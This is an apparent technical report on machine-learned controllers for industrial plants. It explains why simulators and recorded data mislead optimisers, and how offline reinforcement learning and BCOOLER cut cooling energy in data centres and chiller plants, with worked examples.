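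These settings involve trade-offs. Under the study's rate equations, heating the reactor 10 degrees above its best temperature of 427 kelvin speeds up the main reaction by about 30 per cent and the wasteful side reaction by about 40 per cent, if concentrations stay the same. Recycling more gas improves the yield but uses more energy. The plant is most profitable at a single operating point, where it earns about $293 a second.

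Dake and colleagues generated training data by making 200 random changes to the inputs, and held back 30 per cent for validation. The changes covered the whole range the optimiser could later search, so the models never had to predict outside their data. They trained two kinds of model. A hybrid model used the known mass balances, with neural networks only for the reaction rates. A black-box model learned the reactor's entire behaviour from data. They trained each version 20 times from different random starting points.

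Both the hybrid and black-box models passed the usual checks. On the validation data, the typical error in the concentrations was about 2 per cent for the hybrid model and 5 per cent for the black-box model, and all 20 versions of each gave nearly the same predictions. Yet when Dake and colleagues applied the recommended settings to the plant, those from the worst hybrid model lost just over 30 per cent of the achievable profit, and those from the worst black-box model lost more than 50 per cent. Some of the trained models did much better, but an engineer could not have identified them by their fit to the data.

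The models had several profit peaks where the plant had one. Dake and colleagues call the extra ones phantom optima. A small prediction error can create one because profit is the difference between much larger sums. At the best settings, revenue is about $3,940 a second, so a 2 per cent error in predicted output alone would change the predicted profit by $79 a second, more than a quarter of the total. An error that varies between settings can move the peak or add another, though a uniform error might leave the best settings unchanged.

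Two control experiments rule out poor data as the cause. Fitting the correct form of the rate equations to about 0.25 per cent of the data recovered the best point almost exactly. With 1 per cent measurement noise, the loss was only 1.3 per cent. Neural networks also recovered it when trained on reaction rates, which plants normally cannot measure. But when Dake and colleagues continued training those networks on concentrations, the networks usually drifted away from the right answer while still fitting the data well.

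A reinforcement learning policy trained in one of these models would face the same false peaks if its reward were profit. Feedback would not necessarily fix this, because a policy can use measurements to correct deviations from its target, but those measurements would not show that a different target would earn more. Simulators based on physical equations should be less vulnerable if the equations are right, but the hybrid result shows that unknown reaction rates alone can cause large losses.

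### Reducing the gap

The most direct remedy is to calibrate the simulator with plant data. Yokogawa's Mirror Plant, released in 2014, runs a simulator alongside the working plant and keeps adjusting the simulator's parameters until the two match. It can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures. Omata and colleagues demonstrated it using the vinyl acetate simulator in place of the real plant. That is an easier test than using a real plant, whose equations nobody fully knows.

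Calibration adjusts the parameters in a model's equations but cannot add a missing equation. If the model leaves out a side reaction, there may be no parameters that give it the same best settings as the plant. Even with the right equations, many different parameter values may fit records from steady operation equally well. In a method called modifier adaptation, engineers measure how the plant's profit responds to small changes and use this to correct the slopes of the model. The method can find the true optimum with an imperfect model, but it requires experiments on the plant, and the model's profit surface must have the right curvature near the optimum. One of the hybrid models that Dake and colleagues trained had a false optimum in a region where modifier adaptation would fail.

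Engineers can instead train the policy on many versions of the simulator, drawing reaction rates, heat losses or sensor errors at random for each run. A policy that relies on an error in one version will do badly in others. The vinyl acetate studies did this in a limited way, simulating random rain and supply faults but keeping the same underlying plant. In *Tuning the Molecular Weight Distribution from Atom Transfer Radical Polymerization* (2017), controllers for a simulated polymer reactor tolerated noise in the reaction rate constants, the measurements and the actions. The researchers hoped that such controllers would work in a laboratory without much retraining, but left this for later work.

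Training on varied versions of the simulated plant protects only against the differences that engineers think to include. If every version lacks the same side reaction, the policy can exploit that error in all of them. Varying the simulation widely also tends to produce a cautious policy that is not the best for any particular plant. A good average can also hide a severe failure. A policy that gains 5 points in 99 versions and loses 200 in the hundredth still gains almost 3 on average, so engineers need to examine the worst results separately. Varied training also takes many more simulated runs, and *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* points out that detailed models of chemical processes are often already too slow to generate large amounts of data.

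A third approach lowers the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

r′ = r − λu

Here u measures the uncertainty, often as the disagreement between several models trained on the same data, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, and another has a reward of 6 and an uncertainty of 1. With λ = 2, their adjusted rewards are 2 and 4, so the policy chooses the second. If λ is too small, the policy still exploits errors in the model, and if it is too large, the policy stays close to familiar operation and improves little.

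The penalty also fails when the models share an error. In the phantom optima study, the 20 versions of each model predicted very similar concentrations, so a penalty based on those predictions would have been small. Their recommended settings differed much more, and comparing them would have given a better warning, though it would not have shown which settings were right. A simulator based on physical equations gives only one prediction, so engineers have to create the alternatives by varying uncertain parameters.

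Transfer learning uses what a network learned in one situation as the starting point for another. A network trained on steady production has already learned how temperatures, pressures and flows are related, so it may need less new data to learn a product change or a start-up. Transfer learning can also adapt a policy trained in a simulator to the plant, but any further learning there again means trying actions with uncertain effects on real equipment.

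Transfer from production to start-up works less well when the same action has different effects in each. The vinyl acetate plant starts its separation section before its reactor. The line from the distillation column back to the reaction section is not yet available, so the valve on that line cannot control the liquid level in the column. Omata and colleagues controlled the level through the column's feed instead. A policy that had learned to use the valve during production would have to unlearn that response, and further training on start-ups could then make it worse at production unless the engineers kept examples of both in its training data. Hashimoto and colleagues left start-up, and a single policy for several tasks, to future work.

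## Data centre cooling: learning from recorded operation

Training a controller on a plant's own records avoids the errors of a simulator, but the records show only the results of the actions taken. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller this way and let it run the cooling in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China.

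Cooling typically uses about 30 to 40 per cent of a large data centre's electricity. Chillers and cooling towers supply cold water to air-cooling units beside the server rooms. These units blow cold air into aisles between the racks, and the servers blow hot air into the aisles on the other side. Zhan and colleagues controlled only the air-cooling units.

Research on data centre cooling has accelerated since 2016, when Evans and Gao reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut Google's cooling energy by 40 per cent. Lazic and colleagues later criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

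### The room and its records

Each cooling unit has a fan that sets the flow of air and a valve that sets the flow of cold water, so a room with 11 units has 22 actions. The state has about 80 variables, including temperatures and humidity in the aisles, temperatures at the racks, and air and water temperatures at each unit. It also includes the servers' power consumption and the temperature of the incoming water, which affect the room but which the controller cannot change.

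Zhan and colleagues had 20 months of records at five-minute intervals for room A, or about 180,000 samples, and 15 months for room B, or about 140,000 samples. Benchmarks for offline RL often provide a million samples for much simpler tasks.

The records also covered very little of the equipment's operating range. PID loops had controlled the units throughout, and staff rarely changed the temperature setpoints, so fan speeds and valve openings stayed within narrow ranges (the same problem arises in "Two chiller plants: learning during live operation").

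### The reward, term by term

The reward at each step is

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ fₘ³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(Tₙ − ρ_T)) − β₃ Σ oₘ − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(Lₘ − ρ_L))

The term with fₘ, the fan speed of unit m, represents electricity use. A fan's power consumption rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10 per cent saves about 27 per cent. If airflow is proportional to speed, two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed but use a quarter of the power. Coordinating the units can therefore save energy without reducing the total airflow.

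Tₙ is the temperature at sensor n in a cold aisle, and ρ_T is the limit, 25 °C in the production rooms. With temperatures in °C, the penalty for one sensor is 0.05 when the aisle is 3 °C below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 when it is 3 °C above. The penalty starts to rise before the aisle reaches the limit, which gives the algorithm a gradual signal instead of a sudden step.

The valve opening oₘ stands for the extra energy that the chillers and pumps may use to supply more cold water. Lₘ is the temperature of the air leaving unit m, and its term works like the aisle term but has its own limit, ρ_L. Zhan and colleagues added this term on the advice of site engineers. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive and does not change which policy is best in a process that never ends.

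Zhan and colleagues set each weight β to the reciprocal of its term's average in the records, so that all four weighted terms average 1. This is simple, but it makes valve opening count as much on average as fan power, although they describe the effect of valve opening on energy use as marginal. The choice of penalty weights can also determine whether a controller is safe (see "Reward failures: a cooled reactor and a compressed-air station").

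This reward does not make the temperature limit absolute. In a room with ten sensors, the penalties add up to 3.13 if every sensor reads 24 °C, but only 2.56 if one reads 27 °C and the other nine read 22 °C. The second case scores better even though one aisle is 2 °C over the limit. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties of this kind may not ensure safety in some conditions.

### How a missing action comes to look best

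A small example shows how the value function comes to overestimate an action missing from the records, and how the error spreads.

Suppose a controller can run the fans at 80, 60 or 40 per cent, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the room returns to the same state after every step. At 80 per cent the reward is 0.8. At 60 per cent the fans use less power and the reward is 1. At 40 per cent the servers overheat and the reward is −2. The best policy always chooses 60 per cent, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Choosing 80 per cent once and 60 per cent from then on is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Choosing 40 per cent once before returning to 60 per cent is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

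The records contain only fan speeds of 80 and 60 per cent. Suppose the network has the right values for both. Following the simplest pattern in the data, that each 20-point cut in fan speed adds 0.2 to the value, it estimates 10.2 for 40 per cent. This is 3.2 too high and the highest of the three values.

Q-learning now updates the values of the recorded actions, using the highest value in the next state. The value of 60 per cent becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10.2 = 10.18, and that of 80 per cent becomes 9.98. The network extends the line through these two values to 40 per cent, giving 10.38, which raises the other two again in the next round.

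| Fan speed | In the records | True value | First estimate | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.98 | 11.6 |
| 60% | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10.18 | 11.8 |
| 40% | No | 7 | 10.2 | 10.38 | 12.0 |

The error has spread to the two actions that the network originally estimated correctly, and the error for 40 per cent has grown from 3.2 to 5. The policy will now always run the fans at 40 per cent. Its estimated return is 12, but its actual return is −20.

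A single online trial at 40 per cent would give a new estimate of −2 + 0.9 × 12 = 8.8, well below the other two, and the controller would stop choosing 40 per cent. A controller trained only on fixed records cannot run that trial, and more training makes its estimates worse.

### Staying close to the records

One remedy is to penalise the policy for departing from the recorded actions. TD3+BC, a version of TD3 for recorded data, subtracts the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Suppose the operators in the example usually chose 60 per cent, and the penalty for a departure of 20 points is 0.5. With the first estimates, 40 per cent scores 10.2 − 0.5 = 9.7, so the policy stays at 60 per cent. But if the operators nearly always chose 80 per cent, the same penalty would prevent an improvement. Moving to 60 per cent would gain 0.2 but incur a penalty of 0.5, so the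 policy would stay at 80 per cent and continue to waste electricity.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. Taking 1 point off the estimate for 40 per cent fan speed leaves 9.2, so the update uses the correct value of 10 for the next state and the error does not spread. CQL also lowers the estimates for good unfamiliar actions. If the fans had never run at 60 per cent, its estimate would fall from 10 to 9, and 80 per cent would have the higher estimate.

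Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions. It uses a value near the top of what the recorded actions achieved, instead of the maximum over every possible action. In the example, the value it uses is close to 10, and 40 per cent does not enter the calculation. A policy trained this way can combine good decisions from different days, but it cannot learn a better action for a state where the records contain only one.

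All three remedies become more restrictive as the data shrink, because the records cover fewer of the possible actions. In *Look Beneath the Surface*, Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, using records from a moderately good policy. A score of 100 corresponds roughly to an expert policy.

| Algorithm | 1,000,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
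|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 83.7 | 7.4 |
| CQL | 72.5 | 18.8 |
| IQL | 78.3 | 22.5 |
| TSRL | 77.5 | 49.7 |

The data centre controller builds on TSRL, Cheng and colleagues' own method. With the full data, TSRL performed no better than TD3+BC or IQL, but its performance fell much less when it had less data. In another test, Cheng and colleagues removed every sample in which the robot moved faster than a fifth of its top speed. The older algorithms all performed poorly, but with TSRL the robot learned to walk at speeds missing from the data.

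### An earlier system for coal-fired power stations

Some of the same researchers had already applied offline RL in industry. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a system that recommends combustion settings to operators at four large coal-fired power stations in China. The reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and the reduction of nitrogen oxides at 0.2.

Controlling a boiler is a larger problem than cooling a server room. The researchers started with more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls, and merged related ones to get 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions. One to two years of operation, sampled every 20 to 30 seconds, gave 1 to 2 million records. They left out older data because the equipment had changed and worn.

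They doubted that even this much data was enough, so they trained a network to imitate the boiler. Its structure follows the process, from pulverising the coal to burning it and raising steam. The policy learned from both real records and the network's predictions, with two checks on the predictions. In one check, the algorithm adds small random changes to the input and discards the prediction if the output varies too much. In the other, it estimates how densely the records cover that combination of state and action. Where coverage falls below a threshold, it divides the reward by

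1 + κ × (threshold − density)

With κ = 5, a prediction whose density score is 0.2 below the threshold receives half its reward. Predictions in well-covered regions keep their full reward, so the policy can still use them to improve on the operators.

*DeepThermal* also kept safety limits separate from the reward. A second critic estimated future violations of the limits on load, pressure and temperature. During training, the algorithm increased the weight on these violations when the estimate exceeded an allowed level and reduced it when the estimate was lower. The later data centre controller had no such mechanism and relied on the penalties in its reward.

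Operators saw the recommended values on a screen and made the changes themselves. In one test at the Langfang power station, combustion efficiency rose from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent in about an hour. In five other tests at Langfang and Nanning, the largest gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.56 percentage points. Zhan, Xu and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

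The tests lasted only one to two hours, and each compared the best efficiency reached with the efficiency at the start. They do not show whether the gain lasted, or what the operators could have achieved without the recommendations by giving the boiler an hour of close attention.

### Predicting forwards and backwards

For the data centre, Zhan and colleagues again trained a model of the process, but used it to find a compressed description of the room that makes values easier to learn, rather than to generate artificial experience.

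The model represents the room as a graph, with a node for every sensor and cooling unit. Links join sensors that are near each other, and join each sensor to the units that affect it. A graph neural network combines the information at each node with information from its neighbours. Engineers already know which unit cools which aisle, so the network does not have to learn this from the records.

An encoder built from these layers converts the state and action into two shorter lists of numbers, z_s and z_a. A decoder converts them back into sensor readings and control settings, and training penalises any difference from the originals. This stops the encoder from discarding information in the readings.

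Two more networks predict how the compressed state changes. The forward model f takes the present state and action and predicts the change over the next step. The reverse model g takes the later state and the same action and predicts the change needed to get back. The two changes should cancel, so training minimises the time-symmetry loss

ℓ = ‖ f(z_s, z_a) + g(z_s + f(z_s, z_a), z_a) ‖²

Suppose the compressed state is a single number, 4.0, and f predicts a change of −0.5. The reverse model then starts from 3.5. If it predicts a change of +0.5, the state returns to 4.0 and the loss is zero. If it predicts +0.3, the loss is (−0.5 + 0.3)² = 0.04.

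Further loss terms require both models to match the changes in the real records, because two models could agree perfectly by always predicting no change.

The value function works in this compressed space. To train the policy π, the algorithm maximises

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − ℓ(s, π(s))

Q and ℓ both use the compressed forms of the state and the policy's action, and λ sets the weight of the estimated value relative to the two penalties. The squared distance from the recorded action a is the penalty from TD3+BC. The last term penalises actions for which the forward and reverse models disagree. If two unrecorded actions have the same estimated value and are equally far from the recorded action, training favours the one for which the models' predictions are more consistent.

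This allows more freedom than rejecting everything unfamiliar. But the two models learn from the same records, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong, as with the 20 versions in the phantom optima study.

### Time symmetry in a room that loses heat

A physical process has time-reversal symmetry if a film of it played backwards would still obey the laws of physics. A frictionless pendulum has this symmetry, but a server room does not, because in the reversed film heat would flow from cold air into hot servers.

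Friction and irreversible actions can break the symmetry, so Cheng and colleagues use a weaker version. The reverse model is a separate network that receives the action taken during the step. It has to undo the step but need not follow the same law as the forward model.

Suppose the air in an aisle is 10 degrees warmer than the air supplied to it and loses a fifth of that difference each step. The forward change is −2, which leaves a difference of 8. To undo this, the reverse model has to add 2, or a quarter of 8. This calculation is correct and gives a time-symmetry loss of zero, although the reverse rule would be absurd as a physical law because warm air would keep heating itself.

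In this form, the symmetry loss requires each step to be mathematically reversible. This is a less fundamental physical principle than the name suggests, and many processes that dissipate heat can meet it. The loss probably helps with small datasets because a forward model that has fitted noise is harder to reverse consistently.

The requirement becomes less useful when a step removes most of the effect of the starting conditions. If the air lost 95 per cent of the temperature difference in one step, a difference of 10 degrees would shrink to 0.5, and the reverse model would have to multiply by 20 to recover it. An error of 0.1 degrees in the later reading would become an error of 2 degrees in the earlier one, compared with 0.125 degrees in the slower case. The time step therefore has to be short compared with the room's thermal response time.

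Adding reversed steps to the training data is a stronger but riskier use of the idea. *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested algorithms that do this. They improved learning in reversible environments, and in irreversible ones where the best policy had a reason to avoid irreversible steps. In other irreversible environments they made learning worse, because the added steps were physically impossible. For a server room, the reversed data would include aisles that heat up while the cooling units blow in cold air. Zhan and colleagues trained only on real steps and used the reverse model as a check.

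### Savings in the server rooms

Before connecting a policy to the equipment, Zhan and colleagues evaluated candidate policies on recorded data and inspected the actions each would have taken. The chosen policy then sent fan speeds and valve openings directly to the cooling units every five minutes. To avoid abrupt moves, each command was the average of the policy's last five outputs. This slows the response, and a change in the policy's output takes 20 minutes to have its full effect.

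At first, the data centre's operator let the policy control only four cooling units in a room, while PID loops ran the rest. After successful tests, the operator let the policy control six units and then all of them. Zhan and colleagues measured the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers.

| Controller, 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, 5 and 6 May | 4.42% and 4.32% | 6.03% and 6.04% |
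| Policy on 4 units, 7–9 May | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Policy on 6 units, 23–29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Policy on all units, 11–12 November (A) and 30 October–1 November (B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

These are reductions of 14 to 21 per cent. The largest figure, however, comes from comparing 24 hours in November with seven and a half hours in May. Zhan and colleagues chose periods with similar server loads, but other conditions could have changed in six months.

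Two other comparisons make a seasonal explanation less likely. In late October and November, Zhan and colleagues compared the hours just before and after the policy took over all the units. The percentage fell significantly in both rooms, while the server load, incoming water temperature and water pump speed stayed about the same. In room B, they ran the policy on four units for 14 days in June and then PID for 14 days in July. The policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load, and its advantage was larger at high loads.

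The policy saved energy mainly by running the fans more slowly and opening the water valves slightly further. It also kept temperatures more even. During the 14-day runs, those in the most affected hot aisle clustered around 30 °C under the policy, but around both 29 and 31.5 °C under PID. When the load on one rack dropped and rose sharply, a unit under the policy adjusted promptly, while a unit under PID kept its fan speed unchanged.

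The percentages cover the air-cooling units but not the chillers or cooling towers. In room A, where the servers use about 550 kilowatts, a fall from 4.32 to 3.40 per cent saves about 5 kilowatts. In room B the saving is about 7 kilowatts. If cooling took the typical 30 to 40 per cent of this site's electricity, the air-cooling units would account for only about a tenth of the cooling energy, and a 21 per cent saving on them would cut cooling energy by about 2 per cent. Opening the valves further could also move some of the cooling work to the water side. The stable pump speed and water temperature suggest that this effect was small, but neither measures the chillers' electricity use.

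Zhan and colleagues observed no violations of the temperature limit over more than 2,000 hours of operation in 2024. The section "Comparison with conventional control and the evidence for safety" covers what such a record can prove. In the early tests, the units still under PID control provided some protection against a bad decision by the policy.

### Tests on 22 servers

Testing weaker controllers in a production data centre was too risky, so Zhan and colleagues built a small test centre with 22 servers and one cooling unit. The control task was simpler than in the production server rooms, because the controller chose only one setpoint every two minutes, for the temperature of the air entering the unit, and the unit adjusted its own fan and compressor. The temperature limit for the cold aisle was 22 °C, stricter than in the production rooms.

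The training data covered 61 days and about 43,000 samples. They were more varied than the production records because the researchers had deliberately run the testbed under different server loads and settings. Each controller then ran for six hours at a low, a medium and a high load.

Zhan and colleagues compared their policy with PID, an MPC method from Google, IQL, CQL, FISOR (a safety-oriented offline method) and CCA (a cooling controller that uses DDPG). They report that their policy was the most energy-efficient at all three loads and never exceeded the temperature limit. CCA and CQL saved energy but let the cold aisle get too hot.

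CCA failed as the three-action example would lead us to expect. It was designed to learn by interacting with a simulator, but here it learned only from records and had no protection against overestimated values. CQL's failure is more surprising because it is designed to be cautious about unfamiliar actions. However, a familiar action can still overheat an aisle if the reward gives too little weight to temperature or the server load has changed.

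The researchers also tested their method with parts removed. Without the graph structure, the model predicted room B's behaviour less accurately, and the gap widened as it predicted further ahead. Removing the time-symmetry loss also increased the prediction error, and a policy trained without it was much less energy-efficient on the testbed at both low and high load. These results support including the loss, but they do not show whether the benefit comes from physics or whether another way of preventing overfitting would work as well.

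Multiplying the reward's weight on cold-aisle temperature by five or ten had no consistent effect on energy use. At low load, cooling energy was 29.66 per cent of server energy with the default weight and 30.95 per cent with ten times that weight. At high load, it fell from 26.89 to 26.05 per cent. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the reward needs little tuning. But a heavier safety penalty would not normally save energy, so the fall at high load may be due to variation between six-hour runs. Small differences between controllers in these tests could have the same cause.

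The comparison also leaves out some conventional alternatives. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* notes that gradient-based optimisation, a standard engineering method that suits smooth physical systems, is almost absent from research on data centre cooling. In the production rooms, the only baseline was the existing PID control, which often left fan speeds constant for long periods. A simpler controller that coordinated the fans might have achieved some of the same savings.

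Zhan and colleagues designed the system so that engineers can retrain it every few months on new records. Those records would include the policy's own, more varied actions, and so could support further improvements. The team plans to test the system at other data centres and to add a dedicated method for enforcing constraints. They are also recruiting, through their project page, for a start-up that will apply AI to industrial systems. The AIR-DREAM Lab web page of Xiangyu Zhu, one of the study's lead authors, lists no later plant deployment.

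## Two chiller plants: learning during live operation

The server-room records could not show what untried actions would do, so Zhan and colleagues kept their policy close to the recorded ones. A controller that keeps learning while it runs the equipment can try those actions and measure the results. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one such controller, BCOOLER. DeepMind and Google developed it and tested it with Trane, which supplies building management systems. The two test sites were a university plant that cooled several campus buildings and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

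### The plants and the control task

A chiller plant supplies cold water to a building's air-cooling equipment. The water comes back warm, and the chillers transfer its heat to a second loop of water, the condenser loop. Pumps send the condenser water to cooling towers, where evaporation cools it. In cold weather, some plants can cool the building's water without running the chillers' compressors.

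Before the trials, both plants used fixed rules written by engineers to switch machines on and off and choose setpoints. BCOOLER took over these decisions, making them every five minutes. Its state consisted of 50 of the 176 available measurements. Its action had 12 parts, including the water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run. The reward was minus the energy the plant used during each step.

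BCOOLER operated under 59 constraints on its actions, such as a cap on a chiller's temperature setpoint, and 24 on later measurements, such as the temperature of the water reaching the building. It could always obey the action constraints because it chose those values itself. Whether an action would satisfy the measurement constraints depended on the plant's response, which BCOOLER had to predict.

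Neither plant had an accurate simulator. Each plant produced 288 samples a day, and less than a year of logs existed from operation under the old rules. The site managers expected BCOOLER to match the old rules within a few weeks. In three weeks of controlling a plant, BCOOLER would collect about 6,000 samples, far fewer than the 35,000 steps in one training run on the Industrial Benchmark.

### What the networks predicted

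BCOOLER used ten neural networks with the same structure. Each started from different random weights and received the data in a different order. Given a state and an action, each network predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. For each of the 24 constraints, it also predicted the highest or lowest reading in that period.

The training targets came directly from the records. If the plant averaged 480 kilowatts in the 15 minutes after an action, the target was 480 kilowatts. Because no target contained the network's own estimates, an error could not spread as it did in the fan-speed example. But the targets left out every effect that appeared after 15 minutes.

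Some effects take much longer to appear. To limit wear, each chiller could be switched on or off at most once every two hours, so stopping one safely required a forecast of cooling demand for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules to choose how many chillers to run. They also excluded the order in which the chillers start, which the plant can change only every few weeks, and left the remaining decisions to the learned model.

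BCOOLER's horizon is only three steps, so its learned part comes close to making separate setpoint calculations, and Bloor and colleagues note that simpler methods are enough for those. Unlike an ordinary optimiser, BCOOLER learned from the results of its own decisions. Engineers retrained its networks every day on the latest results, and it used the new predictions to choose its next actions.

### Accurate predictions that ignored the controls

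At first the networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions hardly changed when the engineers changed the action. The old rules always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many setpoints had stayed constant throughout the logs. The networks could therefore predict the plant's power from the weather and the cooling load alone.

A simplified plant shows how this happens. Suppose its power in kilowatts is

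power = 0.6 × load + 30 × pumps

where the load is in tons, a unit of cooling equal to about 3.5 kilowatts. The old rules run one pump for every 300 tons. At 600 tons they run two pumps and the plant uses 360 + 60 = 420 kilowatts. At 900 tons they run three and it uses 540 + 90 = 630 kilowatts. A model that leaves out the pumps and predicts 0.7 × load is exactly right in both cases, and in every other case the logs contain.

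The model fails when a controller uses it to choose the number of pumps. At 600 tons it predicts 420 kilowatts for one, two or three pumps, while the true figures are 390, 420 and 450. Its predictions therefore show no saving from switching off an unneeded pump. Validating the model on held-out logs would not reveal the problem, because the same rule chose the number of pumps in those logs.

### Repairing the model

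Luo and colleagues first built tests for this fault. They took a recorded state, changed one action and compared the change in the prediction with the change they expected. One test moved a chiller's setpoint half a degree up or down from 42 °F (5.6 °C), and another changed the number of chillers. In mild weather, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons.

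The expected changes came from cooling engineers and from an analysis of the logs that compared similar conditions. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the errors into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. But the score only measures how well a model agrees with what engineers already believe, so a model that had correctly learned something unexpected could score worse.

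The team next reduced the number of inputs to the model. Among 176 measurements, some will reveal what the old rules were doing, so a network can make its predictions without using the actions. For each prediction, the team started with the few actions that directly affect it and added a handful of important measurements that were unlikely to make the model confuse cause and effect. They also divided the model into submodels with different inputs. A water-flow prediction may need only the flow setpoint and some readings near the pump, while the energy prediction needs nearly every action. Some of these changes increased the ordinary prediction error, but the team accepted this because the model responded to actions more realistically.

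Even then, the model did not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much. They suspected that strong correlations in the old data had hidden the pumps' effect.

The old data can do harm even though the true formula in the pump example fits them as well as the false one does. If they make up ten of every eleven samples, ignoring the pumps adds only a little to the total error, so training does little to correct the mistake. But discarding the old logs also removed examples of weather and loads that BCOOLER had not yet encountered.

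### Choosing an action

Even with only four values for each continuous setting, BCOOLER had about 10 million possible combinations of settings at each step. It built them up one setting at a time and dropped those that broke an action constraint, which left about 100,000. Most were close to the current settings, to allow fine adjustments, and a few were further away.

The ten networks then evaluated every remaining action. Their average served as the prediction, and their standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty. BCOOLER discarded an action if

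predicted reading + α × uncertainty > limit

for any upper limit on a measurement, with the signs reversed for lower limits. Luo and colleagues set the margin α to 1.

In 95 per cent of steps, BCOOLER exploited what it had learned by choosing the action with the lowest sum of predicted power and uncertainty. In the other 5 per cent, it explored. It scored each action by subtracting the uncertainty from the predicted power, then chose one at random, with lower-scoring actions more likely to be chosen.

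Suppose three actions remain and the water supplied to the building must not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C). Actions A and B keep it well below that. With action C, the predicted maximum water temperature is 44.5 °F, with an uncertainty of 1 °F.

| Action | Predicted power (kW) | Temperature check | Power plus uncertainty (exploiting) | Power minus uncertainty (exploring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 5 | Passes | 505 | 495 |
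| B | 480 ± 40 | Passes | 520 | 440 |
| C | 470 ± 10 | 44.5 + 1 = 45.5, fails | Discarded | Discarded |

C would have had the lowest adjusted power for exploitation, 480 kilowatts, but BCOOLER has already discarded it. BCOOLER chooses A when exploiting, although B has a lower predicted power, and favours B when exploring. In Luo and colleagues' formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−0.01 × adjusted power). If power is in kilowatts, that makes B about 1.7 times as likely as A.

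Trying B is useful whatever the result. If the plant uses 450 kilowatts, the networks' predictions will tend to converge on a lower figure after retraining, and exploitation can start to choose B. If it uses 515, they will tend to converge on a higher figure, and exploration will stop favoring B too. One trial may not be enough to show whether B uses less power, because the 15-minute average also reflects the next two decisions.

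With an exploration rate of 5 per cent, BCOOLER explored about 14 times a day. The rate was fixed, unlike that of Feldbaum's ideal dual controller, but BCOOLER used its uncertainty to choose which actions to try and excluded any that it predicted would break a constraint.

The safety margin was modest. Even if the spread of the networks' predictions matched the true size of their errors, and the errors followed a normal distribution, an action that barely passed the check would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time. The networks also learned from the same data, so their predictions could be similar and still wrong, as happened with the vinyl acetate models. The method suits constraints that a plant can occasionally break without harm, and Luo and colleagues say that the sites allowed a small amount of violation. Where a single violation is dangerous, exploration needs stronger protection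 (see "Batch reactors: exploring when every trial is a whole batch").

### Writing down the constraints

A common alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, as in the server rooms. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the plants. Fixed limits were easier to discuss but still hard to specify. Site managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but they had never had to write out every limit in advance as a formula. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

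Some constraints contradicted each other, so at certain steps no action passed all the checks. Others were stricter than necessary. The team found these by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules, which sometimes led to sensible actions that BCOOLER was not allowed to take. Trane and the team then removed the conflicts and relaxed the overly strict constraints.

The old rules also served as a fallback. They ran the plant unless an operator switched BCOOLER on, and control returned to them automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the permitted amount or found no acceptable action. The team or Trane could also switch BCOOLER off, and only a person could switch it back on. The building management system also checked each command for safety and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

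### Three months of alternating days

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days, so that weather and days of the week were similar for both. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each change of controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

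BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This comparison is stronger than the one in the server rooms, where some tests of the policy and PID took place months apart. Engineers had improved the old rules while preparing the sites, so BCOOLER was compared with better rules than many plants have.

Part of the saving came from shifting load from the chillers to the cooling towers. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but makes the condenser water colder, so the chillers use less. The old rules kept the condenser-water setpoint constant. BCOOLER usually set it lower, and the plant's total power tended to be lower when it did.

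BCOOLER satisfied the constraints on measurements most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some violations by both came from limits that were too tight, which the team later corrected. The results suggest that BCOOLER was no worse than the old rules at meeting these constraints, but they do not show that its predictions could enforce a strict limit.

In one trial, from July to November 2021, the measured saving grew over time. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model improved with more data, but they also fixed software during the trial, and the weather became cooler. BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low loads, when the machines had spare capacity and there were more ways to divide the load among them. The saving would therefore have grown in autumn even if the model had learned nothing new. For the same reason, a site that is hot all year might save less.

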